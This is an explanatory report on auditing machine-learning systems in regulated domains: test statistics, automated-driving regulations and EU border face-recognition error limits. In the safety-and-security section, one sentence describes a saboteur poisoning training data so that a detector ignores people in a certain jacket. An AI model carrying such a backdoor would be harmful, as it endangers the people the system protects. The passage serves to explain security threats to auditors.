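# Safety and security standards used to audit machine-learning systems in regulated domains

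## How a legal duty becomes a requirement, a limit and a test

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Carmakers use them to read traffic signs, border agencies to compare faces, clinics to screen photographs of the eye, and banks to score loan applicants. These fields had laws and technical standards long before machine learning, and most of those rules still apply, so someone has to check the new systems against them before they go into service and often again afterwards.

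ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. Those requirements have to exist before the audit starts, and the law rarely supplies them in testable form. A typical statute requires a machine to be safe, but a tester needs to know how many trials to run and how many misses to allow. A chain of seven links connects the two: legal duty, standard, hazard or threat analysis, requirement, boundary value, test and verdict.

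### The chain in one invented case

A moving belt at a recycling plant feeds cardboard into a baler, a press that crushes it. Workers sometimes climb onto the belt to clear a jam. The manufacturer adds a camera and a neural network (a program with millions of numerical parameters adjusted during training) to stop the belt when a person is on it.

The manufacturer has a broad legal duty to sell only machines that pose no unacceptable risk to workers. A machinery standard turns that duty into tasks, such as listing the hazards, estimating them and recording what the engineers did about each. The hazard analysis identifies a sequence in which a worker stands on the belt, the network misses the worker and the belt carries the worker into the press. The engineers use this sequence to write a safety requirement, a statement of what the system must do or avoid so that its failures and limitations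 do not cause unacceptable harm. In this case, the system must stop the belt within one second whenever a person is on it, in the lighting and dust of the feed hall.

No detector is perfect, so the requirement needs a numerical limit. Suppose that workers climb onto the moving belt twice a year, and that the people responsible will tolerate one missed entry in 50 years. There would be 100 entries in that time, so the network may miss at most 1 per cent of them. That 1 per cent is the boundary value, the limit that a measured property must meet for the requirement to be fulfilled. (This is different from "boundary value analysis" in software testing, which means trying inputs at the edges of an allowed range.) Testers then stage entries with dummies and volunteers at a disconnected press, and compare the number of misses with the limit to decide whether the network passes.

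The choice of what to count can hide a network's failures. The belt is empty almost all day, so a network that never reported a person would be right nearly all the time. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about skin cancer, where a program that always answered "no melanoma" would score high accuracy across a whole population. Counting only misses is also inadequate, because a network that kept the belt permanently stopped would never miss anyone. The baler therefore needs a second limit, on false stops. The miss rate also needs a stated unit, because a camera takes many pictures during one entry and the rate per picture is not the same as the rate per entry.

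*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) finds that AI regulations and standards generally assume the same structure of hazards, requirements, metrics and traceable evidence. Real chains are less tidy than the baler's. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and experts' unwritten knowledge, and they can conflict. Many industries therefore expect the maker to write down the whole argument in a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

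### Laws, standards and guidance

The word "norm" covers laws, standards and guidance. A law binds everyone it applies to. A standard is a technical document that experts agree on in a standards body, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Guidance explains how to read a rule. For instance, UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is a draft meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the UN requirements for automated driving in the same way.

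Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that, in a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. In the EU, once the Official Journal cites a standard as a harmonised standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duties.

Some standards cover AI in every sector, and others cover a single industry. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for all sectors cannot contain meaningful pass limits, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Such a standard can prescribe methods, documents and families of tests, but it has to leave the limits to each sector. The baler's manufacturer might take its robustness test from a general AI standard but would still need the machinery sector, or its own risk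 analysis, to set the 1 per cent limit.

### Auditing a product and auditing an organisation

An audit of the baler ends in a statement about that baler. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) covers audits of the company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and processes. Such an audit checks whether the company analyses hazards every time and whether anyone acts on incident reports. A well-run company can still ship a poor detector, so, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, does not establish that a particular product complies with the EU AI Act.

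Product laws often prescribe a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules. Depending on the law, either the maker or an outside body carries it out. ISO/IEC uses the term more widely, for any demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and sorts the people who do it into three parties: the provider (first party), someone with a user's interest in the product (second party), and someone independent of both (third party). A consultant who works under the provider's control still counts as the first party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, which would exclude many commercial certifiers. The phrase "third-party audit" in a company's brochure therefore doesn't show who paid for the audit.

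### Safety and security

Electropedia's *safety* entry, part of the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) defines security as the robustness of an AI system against attackers who target its integrity, confidentiality or availability. Dust on the baler's lens is a safety matter, while a saboteur who adds doctored pictures to the training data so that the network ignores anyone in a certain jacket is a security matter, even if the resulting injury is identical.

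Safety and security requirements need different kinds of limit. Safety engineers usually compute risk from probability and severity, and *The Notion of Security Risk* calls probability misplaced in the security context. In the baler example, dust settles by chance, but a saboteur who knows which jacket the system misses can send someone out in it every day, so "one miss in 100 entries" no longer describes the miss rate. A security requirement therefore states which deliberate attacks the system must withstand, and the analysis behind it lists attackers and their means rather than the faults found in a hazard analysis.

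### Where the limit comes from

A boundary value can have four sources, and they leave an auditor with very different amounts to argue about.

A law can set the numerical limit itself. If the machinery law capped misses at 1 in 100, the manufacturer and auditor would not have to negotiate a limit. But *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found no major AI framework that puts a figure on acceptable risk. It proposes that an authority set a failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies, leaving only the measurement to engineers. Some rules set a benchmark without a figure. The UN regulation on automated driving requires performance at least as good as a competent human driver's (UN News, 2026), so somebody still has to establish how well such a driver performs.

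Engineers can also derive the limit from a tolerable risk, as they did for the baler. Aviation is the classic example. Levy and Perl cite a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ failures per working hour for a critical function such as flight control. Several industries sort such functions into integrity levels, which set how rigorous development and testing must be. A derived limit is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If workers climb onto the belt twenty times a year instead of twice, the same tolerable risk allows only one miss in 1,000.

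Where no rule or standard fits, a regulator and a maker may agree on a limit for one product. In a similar case from nuclear power, the assessment of the safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British power station, used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). Such a limit can fit its product closely, but it gives the next applicant little guidance.

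Otherwise, the maker or operator may have to choose the limit and defend it. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but does not specify the level. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how much room this leaves. Comparing a system with humans requires a choice between the average and the best human, and a program that replaces a dermatologist's check-up needs a higher score than one that supplements a visit to a general practitioner. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) offers a formula for setting the limit. It takes the higher of two numbers: a floor based on the state of the art in the field, and the provider's claimed performance minus a declared tolerance. A provider that claims 97 per cent, declares a tolerance of 2 points and works in a field with a floor of 93 per cent must reach 95 per cent. Where a field has no accepted floor, the limit depends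 mostly on the provider's own claim.

### Why machine learning strains the chain

*ReqToCode* (2026) describes how software standards for cars (ISO 26262), medical devices (IEC 62304) and aircraft (DO-178C) oblige developers to trace every requirement to its implementation and to the check that verifies it. In the baler's old controller, an auditor could find the line of code that cuts the motor when someone breaks a light beam. The network has no line of code that stops the baler for a person in a grey jacket, because training has spread whatever does that job over millions of parameters.

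*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report, CoDANN II, as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper also criticizes neural networks for giving different outputs on the same input. This criticism applies less to a detector like the baler's, since engineers can hold the software and hardware constant so that the same picture always gets the same answer. That doesn't establish how the detector will respond to an untested picture, and Berghoff and colleagues note that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

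Faults are also harder to repair. Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a tester who finds a misclassified picture cannot point to a faulty branch in the code for developers to fix. The developers can retrain the system, but this may change its answers to other pictures, and the old test results apply only to the previous version.

So the audit relies on testing, and a test result holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Makers have to declare those conditions as the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. For automated vehicles, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, lists geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. For the baler, the domain might be one feed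 hall, its lamps, a range of dust levels and adults in work clothes, in which case a test there gives no assurance about a visitor's child.

### How many tests

Suppose that every trial has the same probability p of failing and that no trial affects another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C makes n large enough that a system exactly at the limit would get through with a probability of at most 1 − C. Solving for n gives

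n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With C at 95 per cent and p at 1 per cent, the baler must pass 299 staged entries without a miss. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. For small p, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is close to 3/n, the approximation in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), so a limit of 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion failure-free trials, too many for physical testing. A sample smaller than the formula gives needs justification. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an engineering argument that 14 runs may suffice for 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. The formula gives 22, so the smaller number must rest on some further assumption.

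"95 per cent confidence" means that the test procedure would pass a system at or beyond the limit at most one time in twenty, not that this baler has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. Cen and Alur compare the set-up to a burden of proof. The zero-failure test starts from the presumption that the system is inadequate, and the manufacturer must disprove it. Under the opposite presumption, 20 entries without a miss would be enough, because they give no evidence of a fault.

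The manufacturer also bears a risk, because a network that misses only 0.5 per cent of entries, half the limit, has just a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. Testers can allow for some misses by using a larger sample. If one miss is allowed, the baler needs 473 trials. Testers must choose the plan in advance, because if they start with 299 trials and extend to 473 only after seeing one miss, a system at the limit passes about 7.6 per cent of the time rather than 5. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) works through the example of a stop-sign detector that passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 signs.

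When failures do occur, testers report a confidence interval, a range of failure probabilities compatible with the count. Wiesbrock gives an approximation for large samples: the observed rate p̂, plus or minus z·√(p̂/n), with z at 1.96 for 95 per cent. Five misses in 1,000 entries give 0.06 to 0.94 per cent, just inside the baler's limit. With so few misses, the approximation puts the upper bound too low. The exact binomial calculation gives a one-sided upper bound of about 1.05 per cent, and the baler fails. When an interval ends this close to the limit, an auditor should ask which method produced it. By Wiesbrock's sample-size formula, a test needs about 3,100 trials to pass a system with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent while holding the risks of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a system to 5 per cent each.

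### What the sample has to be like

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. Three hundred pictures of one worker in one jacket, taken within ten minutes, are close to a single trial, because whatever makes the network miss the first will probably make it miss the rest. Medical testers face the same problem when several images come from one patient, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that dividing the data by patient instead of by image can give a better estimate for new patients. The test pictures must also not have been used in training. Where assessors cannot rule out links between trials, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers more cautious bounds that do not assume independence.

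The sample must also be representative, which is a stricter requirement than variety. According to the same paper, the chance of drawing a given test case must equal the chance of meeting that case in operation. Wiesbrock illustrates the error an unrepresentative sample causes with a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent. Another reverses the proportions and measures 86. In Germany, with about three dogs to every four cats, the true figure is 90.7, and both testers would have reached it by weighting their results by that ratio. Test plans that give every combination of conditions equal space are good at finding weak spots, but they distort the overall rate in the same way. The weights are also estimates. If the baler's manufacturer guesses how many jams happen on the night shift, the result should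 include the uncertainty of that guess, which the standard formulas leave out.

An average over a representative sample can still hide a group that the system serves badly. Wiesbrock imagines a detector of people on railway tracks whose miss rate must not exceed 10⁻⁸. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, so with equal numbers of each, the average is about equal to the limit. The remedy is to apply the limit to each group separately, which requires a larger sample. If the baler's auditor wants the 1 per cent limit shown for both workers in dark clothing and workers in high-visibility vests, each group needs its own 299 entries.

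## Automated driving: from limits written into UN regulations to the safety case

Since January 2021, a UN regulation on automated lane keeping has set, in metres and seconds, how much room a car must leave in front of it and which collisions it must avoid. On 24 June 2026, the UN body that adopted it also adopted two regulations on automated driving in general, which let the manufacturer set most of the numerical limits.

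Governments agree on common vehicle rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Many of its members apply the rules through type approval, in which an authority certifies that a vehicle design meets the regulations before the manufacturer may sell it. Other countries that apply the same regulation recognise the certificate.

### Lane keeping under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that, once the driver switches them on, steer, accelerate and brake for long periods. The driver may stop driving but must take over when prompted. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally ends in a controlled stop. The system may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the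 regulation.

The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h, but a system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Within the cap, the manufacturer declares a maximum speed based on how far ahead the sensors can detect an object.

The limits apply to the car's behaviour, so a neural network that finds the lane markings faces the same limits as hand-written code. However, a manufacturer must document the data processing of any algorithm that continues to learn. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues similarly observe in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from a French research project, that none of the performance requirements in the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles refers to an AI component.

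### Following distance and cut-ins

Up to 60 km/h, the minimum distance to the vehicle in front is the car's own speed multiplied by a time gap:

d = v × t

Under Regulation 157, the minimum time gap for a car rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Heavy lorries and buses need 2.4 seconds at that speed, or 40 metres. Gaps for speeds between those in the regulation's table are found by linear interpolation, so a car at 45 km/h needs 1.45 seconds, or about 18 metres. Above 60 km/h, the traffic law of the country where the car is travelling sets the minimum gap.

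Another driver can take that distance away by pulling into it. For such a cut-in, the regulation uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. Suppose that the automated car travels at 60 km/h and another car enters its lane at 24 km/h. The difference is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. Dividing 10 by 12 gives 0.83 seconds, and adding 0.35 gives a threshold of about 1.18 seconds, which at this closing speed is a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car pulls in 12 metres ahead, the system must avoid it. If it pulls in 11 metres ahead, a collision does not breach this rule.

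Multiplying both sides by v_rel shows that the gap must exceed the distance the car needs to lose its extra speed while braking at 6 m/s², plus the distance it closes during a 0.35-second delay. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed difference, a difference of 20 m/s requires a gap of about 40 metres, more than three times the gap required at 10 m/s.

The formula applies only if the other car holds a constant speed below that of the automated car and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement, which is taken when its front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. It does not cover a driver who swerves in faster than that or brakes just after cutting in. For those cases, the regulation imposes a general duty to cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also forbids the system to switch itself off or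 unreasonably change its control strategy because the situation has become difficult.

Regulation 157 defines a set of situations and allows no collisions in them, whereas the baler's network was allowed to miss one entry in 100.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 157 uses the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. The automated system must avoid any collision that the simulated driver would avoid. The rest are classed as unpreventable, although the regulation expects automated systems to avoid some of these as well. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the driver models draw this line for three types of motorway event: the cut-in, the cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle)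 and sudden braking by the car ahead.

The regulation contains two driver models. In the first, the driver does nothing until another car's centre has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that far. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking takes a further 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

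At the same speed difference of 10 m/s, this driver closes 11.5 metres before the brakes act and about 9.5 metres more before the speeds match, a total of 21 metres. The scenario is therefore preventable if the other car leaves its wandering zone 25 metres ahead, but not if it does so 15 metres ahead. The cut-in formula is slightly stricter here. Its 0.72 seconds of visible movement add 7.2 metres to the 11.8 metres, so the system has to cope with a car that was about 19 metres away when it visibly began to move over. The comparison is rough because "visible movement" and "leaving the wandering zone" may not begin at the same instant.

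The second model describes a driver who anticipates. It computes two risk scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score allows for the other car braking hard, and the critical score assumes that the other car keeps its current speed. While the critical score is zero, the driver brakes in proportion to the proactive score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once the critical score rises above zero, braking increases from 4 to a maximum of 6 m/s². For example, a proactive score of 0.5 produces braking of 2 m/s² while the critical score is zero, and a critical score of 0.5 produces 5 m/s².

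Neither simulated driver steers, so a collision that an alert person would have avoided by moving onto an empty hard shoulder can still count as unpreventable. The two models can also disagree about the same cut-in, because one brakes late and hard while the other brakes earlier and more gently. The regulation allows guidance from either, so someone has to choose which model to use.

### How an authority selects tests under Regulation 157

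The manufacturer declares the limits of the system, such as its speed range and the curves it can handle. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then chooses test combinations of speed, target, position and curvature within those limits. The regulation's minimum set of track tests includes a stationary car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² or more, and an obstacle that appears only when the car ahead swerves around it. In a test for false alarms, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole lid or a small branch.

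The driver models help the authority choose difficult tests. Under the first model, a cut-in is "avoidable" if braking below 5 m/s² is enough to prevent a collision, "difficult" if harder braking is needed, and "unavoidable" if even 7.6 m/s² would not be enough. The authority must include difficult scenarios, where they exist, and unavoidable ones. The unavoidable scenarios show whether the system still acts to reduce harm when it cannot prevent a collision. If the authority agrees, the manufacturer may provide documents for these scenarios instead of testing them.

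The pass criteria come only from the technical requirements, which apply to every combination of parameters within the declared limits, so a manufacturer can't prepare only for a published list of speeds and distances. However, Regulation 157 does not specify how many times the cut-in test must be run. If an authority stages ten comparable cut-ins and the car avoids a collision in all of them, the upper bound on its failure probability from the zero-failure formula is still 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Such a test can reveal a design that cannot brake in time, but it is unlikely to reveal a network that overlooks one motorcycle in 50.

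Public-road testing follows the track tests. The authority chooses the routes and times of day, and the drive must cover a list of mandatory scenarios, including merging traffic, changing speed limits and an attempt to switch the system on in a city, which must fail. Once these are complete, the drive can end after either five hours of operation in heavy congestion plus, where the system is designed for it, ten in free-flowing traffic, or 16 hours in total.

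An audit covers what the tests leave out. The authority inspects the manufacturer's hazard analysis, spot-checks selected hazards and simulates a fault in at least one component. Its auditors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the main car safety standards, and able to relate them to UN Regulation 155 on cyber security. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system and report critical incidents. These duties existed before the 2026 regulations, which rely on them much more than the earlier rules did.

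### Why road mileage cannot settle the matter

Counting deaths on the road is a slow way to show that automated cars are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive in a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, titled *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The 3/n approximation gives the same figure (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

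If one person dies during the test driving, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and retraining the network largely resets the count. The road test in Regulation 157, on its most demanding reading, covers about 1,300 miles (16 hours at 130 km/h).

Mileage is more useful for measuring frequent events. Kalra and Paddock put the distance needed to assess reported injuries at 3.9 million miles, which a test fleet can manage. But a record of few minor injuries does not establish a low death rate, because an automated car may fail in different ways from a person. It might avoid nearly every low-speed collision and still drive at full speed into a lorry lying across the road. Authorities therefore need evidence from tests that expose a system to rare dangers more often than ordinary traffic does.

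### The regulations of June 2026

The two new regulations share a technical approach but fall under different treaties. UN Regulation 185, like Regulation 157, falls under the 1958 agreement and works through type approval. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both regulations cover systems that perform the entire driving task, and manufacturers may seek to use these systems on city streets as well as motorways.

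GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session records, lists twelve parties that voted for the global regulation, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Each party decides through its own procedures what to adopt, so the vote alone does not change any country's law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

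Regulation 185 will bind more directly, but later. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules should enter into force in roughly a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives a longer period for Regulation 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, and it enters into force on adoption, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. It will then apply in every party except those that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it.

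In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts give more weight to a company's safety management, its safety case and its reports from vehicles on the road than to "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley likewise found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation. For instance, the draft requires that the system's driving behaviour not cause a collision, but gives no formula like the one for cut-ins to determine which collisions count.

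A safety management system determines who in the company analyses hazards, who may release new software and how lessons from incidents reach the engineers. It has to cover the automated driving system's whole life, with periodic internal and external audits.

In the safety case for a product, the manufacturer describes the operational design domain, makes claims about how the system behaves there, and supports them with arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a city centre and claims that they stop for pedestrians who step out from between parked cars. It might divide the claim into parts: the sensors detect a partly hidden person early enough, the software predicts that the person will walk on, and the brakes stop the taxi on wet cobbles. Each part needs its own evidence, from simulation, track tests or road tests.

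Simulation can repeat the hidden pedestrian scenario a million times, but the results are reliable only if the simulated camera closely imitates the real one. If the software does not reproduce the glare of a low sun, the tests cannot show how the network handles it. The regulations therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. An amendment of 10 June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires them to document the scope and limitations of each set of tools. Under Regulation 157, manufacturers already had to compare simulated results with physical ones, but they cannot use simulation to replace the regulation's track and road tests.

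Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. A recorder in each vehicle stores the data. Large mileages become available only at this stage. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would cover RAND's 275 million miles in a little over three months. But at the death rate of human drivers, about three people would die over that distance, so manufacturers can use in-service reports to correct a safety case, but the reports are a poor substitute for one.

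### Tests chosen from the manufacturer's argument

Under the new regulations, the safety case largely determines the assessor's confirmatory tests. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the test scenarios depend on the system, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the manufacturer's safety claims. The tests may be inside the domain, at its edge or outside it, and they may be virtual if the simulation tools are suitable. For the taxis, if the claim about hidden pedestrians rests mostly on simulations in daylight, an assessor might order a track test at dusk and compare the stopping distances.

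Under the draft, whether a manufacturer has tested enough depends on four things taken together: the environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. The draft states that none of them can show sufficient coverage alone. The proposals differ on sample sizes. One encourages manufacturers to give calculations for the number of people in their user tests. Another covers tests of what happens when the system has to hand over or stop. It removed the references to user numbers and statistical methods and asks for a reasoned choice of scenarios. If a collision occurs during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must also show before approval how it has dealt with the cause.

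The 2026 regulations keep the careful driver but without fixed reaction times. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful human driver as a general comparator. Manufacturers explain how they define and apply it, and no approach counts as better than another. One company might simulate a driver with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, while another might compare its crash rate with insurance records. Each could support a sound argument, but the results would not be comparable.

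### Numbers or arguments

The advantage of a numerical limit is that different people can repeat the test. Engineers in Tokyo and Turin, a journalist or a rival company can all stage the cut-in at 12 metres with a speed difference of 10 m/s and reach the same verdict. This matters especially where one country's approval allows a car to be sold in others. A country that receives a car approved abroad can check the 26.7 metres for itself, but it can't easily repeat an assessor's judgement that a long argument was convincing.

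But a numerical limit can only cover a situation that someone has anticipated. Regulation 157 could cover just a few manoeuvres because it restricted the cars to divided roads without pedestrians. Rules for city driving would have to cover many more situations, such as double-parked vans, hand signals from police officers and children chasing balls. Even the basic categories are unsettled. In May 2026, Sentient Futures, an organisation taking part in the talks, proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The safety case requires the company that knows the system best to identify the situations its cars must handle. Industry associations also welcomed the flexibility it leaves for innovation, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs.

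The manufacturer has the strongest interest in a favourable assessment. It selects the claims, the evidence and often the threshold, and the assessor has to notice what is missing from a document written to persuade. A weak assumption in a safety case may be known only to the manufacturer and the authority, unlike a wrong number in a regulation, which is public.

The FIA, a worldwide federation of motoring organisations, supports the new regulations with reservations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology", and expects the true test to be operation on the road. It also warns that a vehicle's ability to drive does not ensure that ordinary people will know how to use it safely, and that responsibility must not pass to the user while the system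 is driving. Unlike a braking formula, a safety case can address both concerns if the assessor insists on tests with ordinary users as well as the company's engineers.

The argument for numerical limits is stronger for familiar manoeuvres. Engineers understand cut-ins and following distances well enough to set limits for them, and having to meet those limits does not weaken a safety case. China seems to be taking this approach. Its representative told the forum's working party on automated vehicles that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

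Elsewhere, much depends on guidance that was unfinished when the forum voted. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, expected a revised draft to reach the working party in September 2026. The drafting group has three more years, and its open topics include remote assistance for driverless vehicles, in-service reporting and the requirements for the safety case.

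## Face recognition at borders and in identity checks: error rates fixed in advance

A traveller from outside the EU who arrives for a short stay must provide a facial photograph and, in many cases, four fingerprints. A central database, the Entry/Exit System (EES), stores these with the time and place of entry. On later trips, software compares the traveller with the stored record. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets legal limits on how often the software may make each kind of mistake, whereas the UN's new driving regulations let manufacturers set most of the numbers.

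### Four error rates and one threshold

Face-matching software reduces each picture to a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and gives any two templates a similarity score. In verification, the traveller claims to be a particular person and the software compares the two. In identification, it searches the whole database for a match. Each task has two error rates:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the proportion of comparisons between different people that the software accepts as the same person.
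- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the proportion of comparisons between a person and that person's own record that the software rejects.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the proportion of searches that return somebody although the traveller is not in the database.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the proportion of searches that miss a traveller who is in the database.

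The Decision words the FPIR differently, as the proportion of returned matches that belong to someone else. But its measuring procedure follows the definition above, searching without the traveller's own record and counting any match as false.

The operator chooses a threshold, the score at which two pictures count as the same person. Suppose that the testers of a border gate run 100,000 comparisons between different people and 10,000 between pictures of the same person, and get these results:

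| Threshold | False matches | FMR | False non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 0.5% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 0.70 | 50 | 0.05% | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.005% | 240 | 2.4% |

Moving the threshold lowers either the false match rate or the false non-match rate and raises the other, so both need a limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots the false match rate against the threshold so that a buyer can pick the setting that gives a target rate. The EU's limits similarly fix the false match rate and cap the false non-match rate at the resulting threshold.

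### The limits in the Entry/Exit System

At a false match rate of 0.05 per cent, the false non-match rate must stay below 1 per cent for faces and 0.5 per cent for fingerprints. Of the three settings in the example, only 0.70 complies. For identification at a false positive identification rate of 0.1 per cent, the false negative identification rate must stay below 1.5 per cent for fingerprints and 1 per cent for fingerprints and face together. The Decision has no accuracy limit for searches by face alone, which it permits only for law enforcement.

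Searching a database for a face is much harder than verifying one person's identity. In a database of ten million people, a false match rate of 0.05 per cent would produce about 5,000 false matches per search. Keeping the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.1 per cent would require a false match rate of about one in ten billion per comparison, if the comparisons were independent. This helps explain why ordinary searches must include fingerprints.

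The Decision also requires a live image to measure between 600 by 800 and 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, with at least 120 pixels between the centres of the eyes and compression of no more than 20 to 1. The image should be in colour. Border guards may use a near-infrared image for a comparison in exceptional cases, but not to enrol someone, and they may never enrol a scan of the passport's printed page. Slides by Grother, a NIST scientist, show that low-resolution pictures produce false matches, so resolution affects security as well as convenience.

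National authorities check each picture against quality thresholds in separate technical specifications, although these thresholds are not compulsory for pictures taken only for verification. According to eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has led the development of an open-source quality score that follows the Decision, to give countries a common measure. Strict quality checks could lower the error rates by rejecting faces that are hard to recognise. The Decision guards against this with a target of zero for failures to enrol.

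At least once a month, eu-LISA must measure accuracy on travellers' actual data. To measure false matches, the software compares a traveller with randomly chosen records of other people. False non-matches are harder to count because a rejected traveller might really be an impostor, so the Decision describes these comparisons as "assumed" genuine. It gives no sample size or confidence level. Nine false non-matches in 1,000 crossings is a rate of 0.9 per cent, which is under the limit, but the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.6 per cent, which is above it.

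An auditor also needs the 2021 decision that sets separate performance requirements for the matching service shared by several EU databases. The European Commission (2025) cites this decision in setting the service's start date. eu-LISA both runs the system and measures it, although its own *Biometric Technology Evaluation in the EU* recommends independent evaluation as one of the most effective safeguards.

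### Other uses, other numbers

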